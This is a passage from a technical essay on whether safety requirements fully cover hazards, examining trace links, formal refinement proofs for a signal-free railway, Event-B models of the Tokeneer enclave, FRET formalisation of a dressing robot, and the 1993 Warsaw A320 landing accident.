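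At level 3 the specification becomes a formal model, in which the legs can be deployed, retracted or in one of several other states, including "unknown". Every state variable must have an "unknown" value and return to it at start-up or when expected data doesn't arrive. This rule exists because accidents have happened when software treated outdated information as current. It is one of about 60 criteria for complete requirements, most of which are either built into the modelling language or can be checked with simple tools. Checking the criteria can reveal a missing response to lost data, but it doesn't establish that the hazard list is complete.

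Intent specifications also give assumptions their own entries, with links to whatever depends on them. Leveson's main example is TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on most airliners, which advises pilots to climb or descend. It must protect aircraft closing at up to 1,200 knots, because commercial aircraft are assumed to fly at up to 600 knots and two of them can approach each other at twice that speed. If aircraft become faster, engineers can find the figure and revise it. Leveson warns that without such records, people accept the numbers without question and everyone is afraid to change them.

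Another requirement is that TCAS operate in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. The designers assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years, so the assumption covered the period up to about 2010. A written record shows when that period ends, but somebody still has to check the assumption, so some assumptions are also linked to audit procedures at level 6. For example, pilots can switch TCAS to a mode that displays traffic without telling them how to manoeuvre. The designers assumed that pilots would do this on final approach to parallel runways, and an audit can check whether they do it elsewhere.

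### What the semantic coupling study measured

About four years after engineers completed the original TCAS requirements and design, experts discovered that the design did not adequately cover the case where the pilot of the other aircraft ignores an advisory and TCAS has to reverse its advice to its own pilot. No trace link could have exposed this omission, because there was no requirement to link. Adding the requirement forced extensive changes, some of which introduced subtle errors that took years to find and correct.

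Navarro and colleagues use this history to motivate semantic coupling, their term for the pattern of links between two levels. They put requirements in the rows of a matrix and design principles in the columns, and mark each link. A design is uncoupled if the links are one-to-one, loosely coupled if one requirement has several principles, and tightly coupled if the links are many-to-many. They then examine three parts of MAPS.

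- **Control modes.** The robot can follow an automatic planner or an operator with a joystick. Each mode has its own design principle, and both requirements also depend on the principle for choosing between modes. The study classes this as loosely coupled, because engineers who settle that choice first can then change either mode alone.
- **Position finding.** This part is coupled. The laser scanner can take a reading only while the robot stands still, so finding its position and moving depend on each other. A different positioning system would remove the dependence.
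- **Stabiliser legs.** This part is coupled too, because the safety constraints tie the legs, wheels and arm together. A first remedy might be an interlock that cuts power to the motor controller whenever the arm has power.

The study therefore measured the pattern of links by inspection. It did not give coupling a numerical score or change a requirement to measure how far the effects spread. The classification also takes some judgement. In the control-mode example, two requirements share a principle and each also links to another principle, which is many-to-many by the paper's own wording. The result is still useful for hazard analysis because the example of the legs shows that safety constraints can make a design harder to change.

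In the study, a link's meaning depends on what is at its upper end. A link from a functional requirement means that the design principle implements it, and a link from an assumption means that the principle relies on it. But a link from a safety constraint means that the principle could violate the constraint if engineers define the principle badly. Ideally, a safety constraint would have no such links, because then no possible behaviour could violate it. An auditor who treats every unlinked constraint as a gap would mark that ideal design as deficient.

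TCAS has such a warning link. The system receives limited data about an aircraft's performance, so it may sometimes command a manoeuvre that significantly reduces the stall margin. The design principle that records this has an upward link to a safety constraint, apparently because the design may fail to meet that constraint.

### Why the lower items are enough

Hazard H3 on the tile robot links to constraints SC7 and SC8, so it passes any check that every hazard has a requirement. Two of the three causes in its entry involve legs that are not deployed while the arm is out, but the third is the robot falling over while crossing a cover. A robot that drives with its arm stowed and its legs retracted obeys both constraints and can still topple. Another part of the specification may deal with this, but H3 doesn't link to it.

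One TCAS chain is weak in a different place, its constraint on reversing advisories. Links lead from the hazard that TCAS causes a near collision to the constraint that reversals must be "extremely rare", then to a principle explaining when reversals are necessary, and on to the detailed logic. Leveson notes that the constraint is vague and untestable, and she could find no definition of "extremely rare" in the documents she had. Other links from the TCAS hazard analysis end in accepted risks. For instance, engineers have recorded but not removed the danger that TCAS issues no advisory if a pilot switches it on in the middle of a conflict.

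What is missing in these cases is a satisfaction argument, which states why the lower items are enough. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) credits the idea to Zave and Jackson, who expressed it as

S, K ⊢ R.

S is the specification, K is what engineers know about the environment where the system will operate, and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means R follows from S and K together. This relation has the same form as requirement sufficiency in the braking example.

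SC7 is the rule that the arm must not be out when the legs are not. One principle linked to it is that if the legs fail to deploy, MAPS notifies the operator and the automatic planner. A notification doesn't keep the arm still, so SC7 follows only if K includes at least two further facts: the planner sends no arm commands once it has the message, and the message arrives before the next command. The recorded rationale mentions that the planner should send no arm commands, but the linked assumption about the planner is only that it directs and coordinates all automatic operations. Writing out the argument shows that SC7 depends on the behaviour of another program, which the three links on this principle do not show.

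Some researchers divide such an argument into a formal outer argument, which shows that the requirement follows from a description of the system's behaviour, and an informal inner argument, which gives reasons to believe that description. For the robot, the inner argument would have to justify trusting the planner to obey.

Links can also record more of the logic. *Semantic Decoupling* discusses the work of Dick, who proposed adding a written rationale to links, grouping them and giving each group a type. The type distinguishes a requirement that needs all four of its lower items from one that needs any one of the four. Navarro and colleagues left these logical connectives out of intent specifications because they expected them to be difficult to maintain in a large project. That is a reasonable objection, but without the connectives, an engineer who deletes one of the four items can't tell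 from the links alone whether the requirement still holds.

Automated tools have mostly addressed the easier problem of deciding whether a design item belongs with a requirement, rather than whether all the linked items together fully satisfy it. *Leveraging Transformer-based Language Models to Automate Requirements Satisfaction Assessment* (2023) makes this distinction and reports that very little research had addressed the second problem.

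### Which requirements a proof uses

If engineers write S, K and R in a formal language, a program can work out which parts of S and K the argument needs. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) presents an algorithm for this. A solver can prove a requirement by assuming that it is false and deriving a contradiction with the model. Many solvers can also report a subset of the model's statements that is enough to produce the contradiction. The algorithm uses these subsets to search for a minimal set, where removing any one statement would break the proof.

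One minimal set may not be the whole story. Suppose, as an invented version of the tile robot, that the specification contains four statements:

- A: the arm's controller ignores commands unless the legs are deployed.
- B: the planner sends arm commands only when the legs are deployed.
- C: MAPS logs every movement.
- D: the arm moves only when its controller acts on a command from the planner.

The requirement that the arm move only when the legs are deployed follows from A and D, and also from B and D. A tool that stops after one proof may report only A and D. An engineer who reads these as the complete links could then delete B as unnecessary and so remove a second safeguard.

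Murugesan, Whalen and colleagues (2016) proposed complete traceability to deal with this. It covers every way the requirement can be satisfied, here {A, D} and {B, D}. D is in both sets, so the requirement fails without it. If either A or B is lost, the other can replace it. C is in neither set, so it serves either another purpose or none.

Ghassabani and colleagues note that the same information can help to measure whether a set of requirements is complete over a model. If part of the model plays no role in proving any requirement, the requirements may leave its behaviour unconstrained, or the part may be superfluous. Either way, an engineer knows which part to investigate. But the calculation covers only what is in the model, so if nobody has modelled the cover that the robot drives across, no minimal set will include it. In their experiment, they measured the algorithm's speed and the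 size and variety of its sets, but did not test whether the sets helped engineers find more hazards.

### Traceability in real projects

The available counts suggest that many projects struggle with the trace links themselves, before anyone asks whether the linked items are enough. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mader, Jones and colleagues (2013) evaluated the traceability information in 10 submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. They report that the information regulators receive is often so weak that it casts doubt on a product instead of supporting it.

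*Traceability gap analysis for assessing the conformance of software traceability* (Rempel, Mäder and colleagues, 2015) compares projects with the guidelines that apply to them. Its method extracts the types of item a guideline requires and the links it prescribes between them, then searches the project's data for missing paths, redundant links and inconsistencies. None of the seven safety-critical software systems analysed in the paper conformed fully.

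These samples are small and more than ten years old, so they can't support an estimate for industry today. A single missing link can also keep a project from conforming fully. Still, both studies covered projects where safety gave engineers a strong reason to keep good records. Maintenance seems to be part of the problem. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang cite interviews by Cheng and colleagues in which safety experts reported "no effective mechanisms for managing change" in safety cases.

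According to a seminar description from Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, guidelines prescribe traceability for two reasons. It is an indirect sign that a team has followed good practice, and it is meant to show directly that the team explored specific hazards and that the product fully addresses them. Poor links cast doubt on both claims, but good links on their own support only the claim that the team followed good practice, as H3 shows.

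### 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens to trace links when engineers translate requirements into logic. The team started with 146 requirements in ordinary English, all derived from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress. They rewrote these as 117 distinct formal requirements using FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into temporal logic, which can state precisely what must happen and when. An expert on the robot and an expert on FRET checked every result.

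Some requirements were split, such as S17, which addresses a user who gets in the robot's way. It became three requirements: pause and remind the user to keep still, alert a user who leaves the operating range, and make an emergency stop when there is a risk of collision. Other requirements were merged. S11 came from a different stage of the dressing task, but its formal version was identical to the first part of S17. The study doesn't give separate totals for splits and merges, and they can't be worked out from the net fall of 29, since splits add requirements and merges remove them. Requirements about the team's capabilities and authority fell from 34 to 20 and those about safety and risk from 48 to 42, while those about control and coordination stayed at 10.

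One-to-one links cannot represent this, because S17 needs links to three formal requirements, one of which also needs a link to S11. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore kept S11 and the first part of S17 as separate records, even though they count as one formal requirement. If they had deleted the duplicate, an engineer who later revised the dressing stage behind S11 might have removed the pause without learning that it was also needed to prevent another hazard.

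Merging requirements can also lose content. One requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same formal requirement, that the feedback stops once the robot detects speech. A robot that never listens satisfies this requirement because it never detects speech. Both original requirements are linked to the formal one, even though it doesn't require the robot to listen.

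The translation also required people to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one place and five ticks of the system's clock in another. "A high level of accuracy" in detecting potential collisions became a probability of at least 0.9, based on the robot expert's laboratory experience. The hazard analysis had recommended that the robot pause if the user moves while close to it. A detected collision risk now triggers the pause in S11, so together the formal requirements allow up to a 10% chance of missing a risk. As printed, the two formal requirements also use different variable names for a detected collision, so a proof tool would not connect them unless someone added that the names mean the same thing.

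FRET can also check whether any implementation could satisfy a whole group of requirements at once. The check found two conflicts among the communication requirements. One requirement is that the robot immediately confirm any ambiguous or risky command. Another is that it use several ways of communicating before it confirms an incomplete spoken command. When a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot can't meet both requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a correction and reran the check, but they don't report the outcome. Four groups of safety requirements failed the check at start-up, which the researchers attribute to missing assumptions about the robot's initial state.

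Every requirement in these conflicts traces back to a hazard, so the requirements would have passed a traceability audit. A team might also be able to prove them sufficient, because contradictory component requirements logically imply every system goal, including the goal that no hazard occurs. A team that proves sufficiency therefore also has to show that some system could meet all the requirements at once.

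## Carrying a hazard list down by formal proof

Trace links record where each lower-level item belongs, but people still have to judge whether the linked items are enough. Formal refinement replaces part of that judgement with proof. Engineers prove that the detailed system can do only what the brief description allows. Given this proof, and under two conditions, a hazard list that covers every loss in the brief description also covers every loss in the detailed system.

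### The argument and the two ways it fails

Start with an upper level whose hazard list H has hazard coverage. Engineers then write a more detailed description, which an abstraction mapping α connects to the upper level. The argument needs two conditions:

- Behaviour condition: if t₀, t₁, …, tₙ is a behaviour of the detailed system, then α(t₀), α(t₁), …, α(tₙ) is a permitted behaviour at the upper level. Several detailed steps may map to one unchanged upper-level state, so repeated states don't matter.
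- Loss condition: if a detailed state t is a real loss, then α(t) is a listed loss.

Suppose the detailed system reaches a real loss tₙ. The behaviour condition ensures that the mapped sequence is permitted at the upper level, and the loss condition ensures that it ends in a listed loss. The upper level has hazard coverage, so some α(tᵢ) along the way is in H. The detailed system therefore passes through a listed hazard before the loss, which is what hazard coverage at the lower level means. Engineers can repeat the argument for each further level.

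Requirement sufficiency needs only the behaviour condition to carry down. If no permitted upper-level behaviour contains a hazard, no detailed behaviour can contain a state that α maps to a hazard. Cause coverage does not carry down at all, because the argument shows that the system entered a hazard but not how, and every new part adds ways to enter it.

The argument can fail because the mapping is wrong, and real accidents have begun with such errors. Suppose α calculates each aircraft's height from its altimeter, and one altimeter reads 500 feet too high. Two aircraft about to collide may then count as safely separated. The proofs still hold if the formulas contain only the readings and not the true heights.

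The argument also fails if the lower level contains behaviour that the upper level's vocabulary cannot express, as with the smoke-filled cabin. Correcting α won't help, because the upper level has no suitable state to map that behaviour to. Someone has to add words to the upper level's vocabulary and then review the hazard list.

### Trains without signals

Ladkin first used stepwise refinement on a protocol for mobile phones. The top-level description was a simple queue, in which messages come out in the order they went in. His colleague Dirk Henkel wrote out the proofs from the queue down to the protocol, which took about 100 pages. Ladkin admits that other systems may not have such a simple top-level description.

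Some German railways run trains without signals on lightly used single-track lines. A dispatcher keeps track of the trains, and a driver may enter the next stretch of line only after requesting and receiving clearance. In *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin (2009) used Ontological Hazard Analysis to take this procedure from a very small description down to program code.

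Level 0 has two kinds of object, vehicles and blocks (sections of track), and three relations between them. A vehicle can be in a block (in), have permission to occupy it under central responsibility (ZV), or have permission to occupy it under local responsibility (LV). Central responsibility is normal scheduled running, and local responsibility covers special runs where the driver proceeds on sight.

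In his dissertation on the same case, *Systemanforderungsanalyse von Bahnbetriebsverfahren mit Hilfe der Ontological Hazard Analysis*, Sieker (2010) explains how to find every safety requirement in this vocabulary. One train and one block give three yes-or-no statements, so there are 2³ = 8 possible situations. A requirement allows some of these situations and forbids the rest, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible requirements.

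With two trains, there are six statements and 2⁶⁴ possible requirements, far too many to read one by one. But every requirement is equivalent to a set of simpler ones of the form "if these statements hold, so does that one", so Sieker had to examine only those. After discarding the ones that were equivalent to others or irrelevant to safety, the team had six postulates. In the table, 1 and 2 stand for two different trains, and all the statements concern the same block.

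| | Postulate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | ZV₁ → ¬LV₁ | A train with central permission has no local permission |
| P2 | ¬LV₁ ∧ in₁ → ZV₁ | A train in the block without local permission has central permission |
| P3 | in₁ ∧ ZV₁ → ¬LV₁ | A train in the block with central permission has no local permission |
| P4 | LV₁ → ¬ZV₂ | If one train has local permission, the other has no central permission |
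| P5 | in₁ → ¬ZV₂ | If one train is in the block, the other has no central permission |
| P6 | ZV₁ → ¬ZV₂ | Two trains never both have central permission |

P3 follows from P1, and P5 follows from P2, P4 and P6, so four postulates would have been enough, though the redundancy does no harm. Together the postulates ensure that two trains can be in the same block only if both have local permission. Sieker argues that larger groups of trains need no further postulates, because on a single track any dangerous encounter involves two trains at a time. He excludes double-track lines from the study.

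This is a much stronger completeness argument than a team can usually give. No requirement that can be expressed in the same vocabulary is missing, unless the team misjudged one of the candidates. But the vocabulary has no words for speed, derailment or the condition of the track. A train that takes a curve too fast and derails, alone in its block, satisfies all six postulates. Stuphorn and colleagues therefore describe the postulates as complete relative to the expressions of the language.

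Two trains could also collide without violating any postulate, because the postulates allow both in one block if both have local permission. The drivers are supposed to see each other in time to stop, but Level 0 has no terms for visibility or stopping distance.

### From blocks to messages

At Level 1, the team divides blocks into stretches of line between two reporting stations and tracks inside a station. Under the meaning postulates, for example, a train is in a block if it is between the two stations that bound the block, or if the block is a station track and the train is on it. Each Level 0 postulate yields two Level 1 postulates, one for each kind of block, for a total of twelve.

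Level 2 adds requests for clearance, grants and refusals of clearance, and whether the dispatcher knows of an obstruction. Since the team had already established that the Level 0 postulates were sufficient, it needed only enough new postulates to prove those. Stuphorn and colleagues count two:

- If a train has clearance and there is no known obstruction, it may occupy the block under central responsibility.
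- If one train has clearance for a block, no other train has clearance for it in either direction.

Their negations are the new hazards at this level. A train might have clearance and no known obstruction when the conditions for occupying the block are not met, or two trains might have clearance for the same block.

The proof of P6 shows how little railway knowledge these proofs require. By a meaning postulate, a train has central permission only if it has clearance. So if train 1 has central permission for a block, it has clearance for that block. Train 2 then has no clearance for the block, and therefore no central permission.

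Other proofs rely on a diagram of the states in a journey. The train waits at a station, its driver requests clearance, the dispatcher grants or refuses it, and the train travels to the next station. Sieker adds a third safety axiom, that only the transitions in this diagram occur. He says that it looks like a reliability requirement but belongs among the safety axioms because the analysis depends on it. By adding it, he assumes that the real railway meets the behaviour condition. A driver who sets off without clearance violates the axiom, and the proofs don't cover what happens next.

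The diagram includes a state in which a train is under way with clearance when an obstruction appears on the line. The rulebook doesn't specify clearly what should happen next, and Sieker counts finding such gaps as a benefit of formal analysis. But his printed proof of P2 also omits this state, because it assumes that any train in a block without local permission is under way with no known obstruction. In the omitted state, the train is in the block without local permission, and it no longer has central permission either, because a meaning postulate makes central permission depend on there being no known obstruction. This contradicts P2, so the proof as printed covers only journeys on which no obstruction appears.

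The printed proof of P4 has a different flaw. P4 concerns a train with local permission, but the proof starts from a train without it. P4 still holds in the model, but only because no train in the diagram ever has local permission. The proof therefore provides no evidence about how scheduled trains and trains running on sight would interact on a real line.

Ladkin has argued that stating exactly what would have to be proved matters more than carrying out such proofs. These two errors suggest that carrying them out, preferably with a proof checker, matters too.

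Level 3 adds four types of message: a clearance request, a clearance, a refusal and an arrival notice. "The train has clearance" now means that the dispatcher sent the clearance message and the driver received it correctly. Several Level 3 states can map to one Level 2 state. For instance, the Level 2 state stays the same while a request is on its way.

Sieker found a new danger here. Suppose two trains are due at the same next station from different directions. The dispatcher clears the first, but the message arrives garbled and the driver of the second takes it as their own clearance. The driver would notice and ask if the destinations differed, but because they are the same, nothing seems wrong, and the second train may enter a stretch of line that nobody has found to be clear. Nobody could have described a garbled message at Level 0, but the second train would be in a block without either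 kind of permission, which violates P2, so the garbled message is a new cause of a hazard that was already on the list.

### Code, and what the proofs leave over

Phil Thornley, a SPARK specialist, wrote the program. SPARK is a programming language based on part of Ada. The programmer writes annotations that state what must be true before and after each procedure, and tools help to prove that the code meets them. Stuphorn and colleagues report completed proofs that the code meets its annotations and that the annotations meet the Level 3 description.

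Even at this level, the argument needs an abstraction mapping. If the program records a train's station as A and shows no active movement, Sieker counts the train as standing at A. He counts a request as sent once the procedure for sending it has finished. The tools can prove that the program updates its records correctly, but not that the train is at the recorded station.

Stuphorn and colleagues conclude that no risk remains in the logic of the program design. They set aside risks from the compiler, the hardware, the communications and the people, who might, for example, not use the system as intended. This is sensible because engineers can assess those risks with data from other projects. But the list includes only risks to the train-dispatching procedure as Level 0 describes it. The derailment on the curve is missing because it was never part of the analysis.

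As a conventional check, Sieker also combined nine relations from the Level 2 vocabulary with eleven HAZOP guide words, such as "early", "reverse" and "part of", and asked whether each of the 99 combinations described a danger. After completing Level 3, he concluded that the procedure prevented nearly all of them. The one genuine hazard that remained was a tree falling onto the line in front of a train, which no operating procedure could fully exclude.

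Two other answers depend on assumptions. If a train breaks apart and leaves cars in the block, the procedure relies on a rule that no one sends the arrival notice until someone has seen the end of the train. Sieker also assumes that dispatchers never grant clearance by mistake, because he treats people as perfect robots. He defends this by arguing that computers could take over the communication. That is reasonable for a proposed computer system, but the result doesn't apply to the railway as people operate it by radio.

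### A car network that outgrew its vocabulary

The second case study concerns the network that carries data between the sensors, controls and actuators in a car. Stuphorn started from a richer description than the one for trains and used HAZOP to guide the refinement. The first vocabulary had 14 elements, such as the wiring and the deadline of a transmission. Combined with 13 guide words, they gave 182 possible deviations, of which 59 made sense.

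The team tried to write each deviation in the formal vocabulary. "Information is reversely transmitted" was easy to write as a network interface whose output equals the inverse of its input. "The network has no shielding" was harder because the first version of the vocabulary had no term for shielding. Whenever the team could not write a deviation, the missing term became a candidate for the next version.

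At first the team could express 32.2% of the deviations, then 84.25%, and 95.03% in the third iteration. The first figure is 19 of the 59. No whole number out of 59 gives either of the later percentages, so the list of deviations must have changed too, presumably because each new term can be combined with the guide words.

The remaining 5% are deviations that the team could describe in ordinary language but not in the formal one. No proof in the formal language can cover them until someone adds the terms. Sieker sees the rising share as a sign that the process converges on a vocabulary that can describe every deviation. At 100%, the team could formally express every deviation it had found, but it could still have missed dangers when applying the guide words, since a property nobody has thought of is missing from both the vocabulary and the list.

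For the trains, the team proved that the code satisfied the upper levels. For the car network, it instead drew a small graph of possible causes for each deviation and combined the graphs into a fault tree with about 150 nodes, which engineers can use to calculate the probability of failure. Students built the tree as an exercise, and Stuphorn and colleagues say it isn't necessarily one they would trust. They left out faults in the specification because they expected engineers to remove them before building the system, and they did not check whether the failures in the tree were independent.

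*Case Study, Continued*, a textbook chapter on a similar car network, shows how one step adds an entry to the analysis. "Lost message" is on the Level 0 list, but Level 0 lacks the vocabulary to analyse how a message gets lost. Level 1 divides messages into packets. A packet can disappear because the cable is broken, its error check fails, or it collides with another packet and the collision goes undetected. The undetected collision is a new entry because Level 0 had no term for it.

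This new entry depends on the design. If each device transmits only in its own time slot and the clocks agree, packets don't collide. The chapter's work on Level 1 ends with nine entries still to analyse. According to the chapter, hazard analysis still means thinking of as many hazards as possible, even with a controlled vocabulary.

### Refinement in Event-B

The modelling language Event-B comes with tools that generate the necessary proof tasks and complete many of them automatically. A model has variables, invariants (statements that must always hold) and events. Each event has a guard, the condition under which it can occur, and an action, which changes the variables.

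To refine a model, the engineer adds or replaces variables and writes a gluing invariant, J(v, w), which states how the upper-level variables v correspond to the lower-level variables w. This generalises the abstraction mapping, which is the special case v = α(w). Suppose a lower-level event has guard H(w) and changes w to F(w), and it refines an upper-level event with guard G(v) that changes v to E(v). In the simplest case, the engineer must prove

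J(v, w) ∧ H(w) → G(v)

J(v, w) ∧ H(w) → J(E(v), F(w)).

The first formula means that the lower-level event can occur only when the upper-level event could occur. The second means that the two states still correspond afterwards. An event that is new at the lower level must leave v unchanged, so the engineer proves J(v, F(w)) instead. If the states correspond at the start, they correspond after every step, and every run of the detailed model matches a permitted run of the upper one. That establishes the behaviour condition for the model.

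### SHARCS and the secure enclave

Event-B has no procedure for choosing which dangers to model or what to add at each level. Salehi Fathabadi, Snook and colleagues (2024) combine it with an analysis based on STPA in *Systematic hierarchical analysis of requirements for critical systems*. They call the method SHARCS and demonstrate it on Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room, or enclave, with smartcards and fingerprints.

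The top level includes only users, their authorisation and the enclave. The invariant is that everyone in the enclave is an authorised user:

inEnclave ⊆ authorisedUser.

The entry event has a guard requiring the user to be authorised, and with this guard the tool proves the invariant. The team lists two failures at this level: an unauthorised user gets in, or an authorised user can't.

*SHARCS* (Salehi Fathabadi, Hoang and Butler, 2026) summarises six steps that engineers repeat at every level. They draw a diagram of who can act on what, then look for actions that could cause a failure, much as in STPA. They write the level as an Event-B model, then prove its properties and run scenarios on it. They correct any problems and, finally, choose components to deal with the remaining dangers. The next level covers those components, which for Tokeneer are a secure door, a lock, an alarm, a card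 and a fingerprint check.

In the refined model, users can enter when the door is open, and the guard no longer includes authorisation. To satisfy the first formula above, the team had to prove that anyone who can enter through the open door is authorised. The proof failed because an unauthorised person could slip in behind an authorised one, and this exposed an assumption about tailgating that the team hadn't stated.

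At first the team added an invariant that everyone standing at an open door is authorised. To maintain it, they restricted the model so that users could approach the door only when it was closed, and open it only if everyone beside it was authorised. The proofs then succeeded, but when the team ran scenarios, they found that an authorised user inside the enclave could not open the door to leave while an unauthorised person stood outside.

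The two top-level failures concern getting in, so neither describes a person who can't get out. The team could have listed this failure from the start, because the top-level vocabulary already included leaving. A proof of the security invariant would never reveal the gap, because the invariant still holds when an authorised user is trapped. This is good evidence for repeating the analysis at each level.

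The team then relaxed the model so that, whenever the door is open, there must be someone in the enclave or at least one authorised user at the door. They assume that authorised users will stop tailgaters. Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues consider this more realistic, but acknowledge that it relies on stronger assumptions about people. The enclave's security now depends partly on whether an employee will confront a stranger at the door, which can't be proved in the model.

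The later levels produced more findings of this kind. The alarm sounds if the door stays open too long, but people may start to ignore it if there are too many false alarms. The fingerprint check prevents people from using someone else's card, but the fingerprint reader may fail to recognise the card's owner. The list had included authorised users being unable to get in from the beginning, but nobody could have described a misread fingerprint as a cause at the card level. The analysis also showed that the lock might open before the fingerprint check finished. To rule this out, the team would have to verify the lock, which it had introduced two levels earlier.

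SHARCS therefore combines both answers to the completeness question, using proof to carry the top-level invariant down and a fresh analysis to look for new causes and for failures missing from the list. The evidence that it works well comes only from Tokeneer and a railway level crossing. Both are familiar examples, and Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues acknowledge that prior knowledge of them may have affected the results. They did not compare SHARCS with a single analysis of the finished design, so the study doesn't show how many dangers the repeated analysis finds that a single one would miss.

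### What refinement does not preserve

Refinement lets designers remove behaviour, and they can remove too much. In the train study, the dispatcher's program gives clearance only if no train is at the next station and none already has clearance to go there. If two trains stand at neighbouring stations and each needs to go to the other's station, both wait forever. This violates no postulate, because the trains can't collide if they never move.

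Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the system can do its job. Sieker used SPIN, a model checker that explores a model's possible states, and concluded that the system can operate without deadlock. Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues ran scenarios to check that authorised users could get in. Their method checks that the model does not block such actions, but not that they eventually happen.

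Secrecy can also fail, less obviously, when a programmer settles a choice that the specification left open. In an invented addition to Tokeneer, the specification allows the display to show either "try again" or "see the guard" after any refused entry. A programmer makes it show "see the guard" if the card has been reported stolen and "try again" otherwise. The specification allows every run of this program, so the program is a correct refinement. But a thief with several stolen cards can now find out which ones have been reported.

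This secrecy requirement fails because it compares runs. For every run with a reported card, there must be another possible run where the thief sees the same message but nobody has reported the card. The original specification satisfies this because either message can appear in either case. The programmer then removes some of the allowed runs, including the matching ones. A property of single runs can't fail in this way, because if every run in a set avoids a hazard, so does every run in any subset.

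In *Hyperproperties* (2010), Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties. Refinement preserves the ones that remain true whenever runs are removed. For example, if the specification requires the same message after every refusal, no refinement can make the messages differ. Engineers can therefore protect some secrets by writing a stricter specification, but they have to recognise the need before the programmer chooses between the allowed messages.

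Requirements about frequency have the same problem. The requirement that the dressing robot detect at least 90% of potential collisions applies to many runs taken together. If engineers model the sensor as something that may or may not detect a collision, a sensor that never detects one is a valid refinement. To preserve the 90% requirement, they need a refinement method that tracks probabilities.

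A formal proof carries timing and physical properties down to the program only if the model includes them. In the Tokeneer model, the door is open or closed and locked or unlocked. SHARCS likewise divides continuous quantities into discrete values. The Level 0 description of the trains has no lengths, speeds or clocks. If a heavy train needs 900 metres to stop and the driver first sees a fallen tree 600 metres ahead, the train will hit it even if every message was correct and the program met its specification.

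## How a safety requirement loses its intent

The railway proofs connect formulas with other formulas. They can't show that the formula at the bottom still means what people meant by the requirement at the top. Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of York, treat keeping that meaning as a duty of its own. It is one of five principles that they drew from software safety standards and good practice:

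- Principle 1: engineers define safety requirements that address the software's possible contributions to system hazards.
- Principle 2: they maintain the intent of those requirements as they decompose them.
- Principle 3: they show that the software satisfies the requirements.
- Principle 4: they identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that their own design decisions introduce.
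- Principle 4+1: they establish the other four with as much confidence as the software's contribution to risk demands.

Under Principle 1, the requirements have to name specific failures. Some infusion pumps had "key bounce", where the software read one keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres per hour could get 100. A general requirement for correct software doesn't direct anyone's attention to that fault. The last principle applies to all the others, which is why it has an unusual number. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a hard-wired system backs up the computerised one that protects the reactor, so the software needs less evidence than it would if it were the only protection.

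In *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly explain the "intent" in Principle 2 as what people meant by the high-level requirement, including what they only implied. They note that people commonly leave a lot of information unstated or deliberately undefined. Software can therefore satisfy every detailed requirement and still defeat the purpose of the original one. In their earlier paper, Hawkins and colleagues judge that the standards cover satisfaction of requirements well and all call for traceability, but do less to make engineers record the reasons for the traceability links.

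### "On the ground" at Warsaw

The example for Principle 2 is the landing accident at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. Besides its wheel brakes, the aircraft had thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forward, and ground spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift. Opening either in flight could be catastrophic, so the designers set a valid requirement that they work only on the ground.

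Software can't directly observe that an aircraft is "on the ground", so the designers had to map that phrase to conditions the software could observe. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the exact conditions. Once the crew had selected the ground spoilers, they extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed, whatever the wheel speed. Compressing each shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg. Hawkins and colleagues give 12 tons for each gear, which is roughly the load for both together.

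The wheel brakes had a separate rule based on wheel speed. The Commission gives the threshold in one place as 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates, and in another as 72 knots.

The pilots approached the 2,800-metre runway about 20 knots faster than normal because other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can take away much of an aircraft's lift. Ladkin points out in his notes to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* that the extra speed keeps the aircraft floating over the runway if the expected loss of airspeed doesn't come. The pilots also banked to the right against a crosswind, but the wind had moved round behind them, and they touched down with a tailwind of 18 knots, above the limit of 10.

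| Seconds after first contact | Metres past start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right shock absorber compresses |
| 3 | 1,028 | Nose wheel touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left shock absorber compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
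| 34 | 2,890 | Aircraft hits the embankment |

Hawkins and colleagues attribute the delay to the aircraft's bank, which put the weight on one landing gear, and to wheels that slid on the water instead of spinning up. Flight recorder data suggest that speed mattered too. The bank had fallen from 3.2 degrees to 0.7 by the time the nose wheel touched down, but the left shock absorber took another six seconds to compress because the wings were still carrying too much of the weight. An analysis by the French manufacturer Aerospatiale confirmed that the aircraft had to slow down before both shock absorbers could compress far enough.

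In those nine seconds the aircraft used 755 metres of runway. The Commission calculated that, at the average deceleration achieved, the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more runway than it had. At the same rate, about 2.1 m/s², an aircraft that braked from first contact would have stopped some 200 metres before the end of the runway. This is a rough calculation, and the real margin would have been smaller because no brake works instantly.

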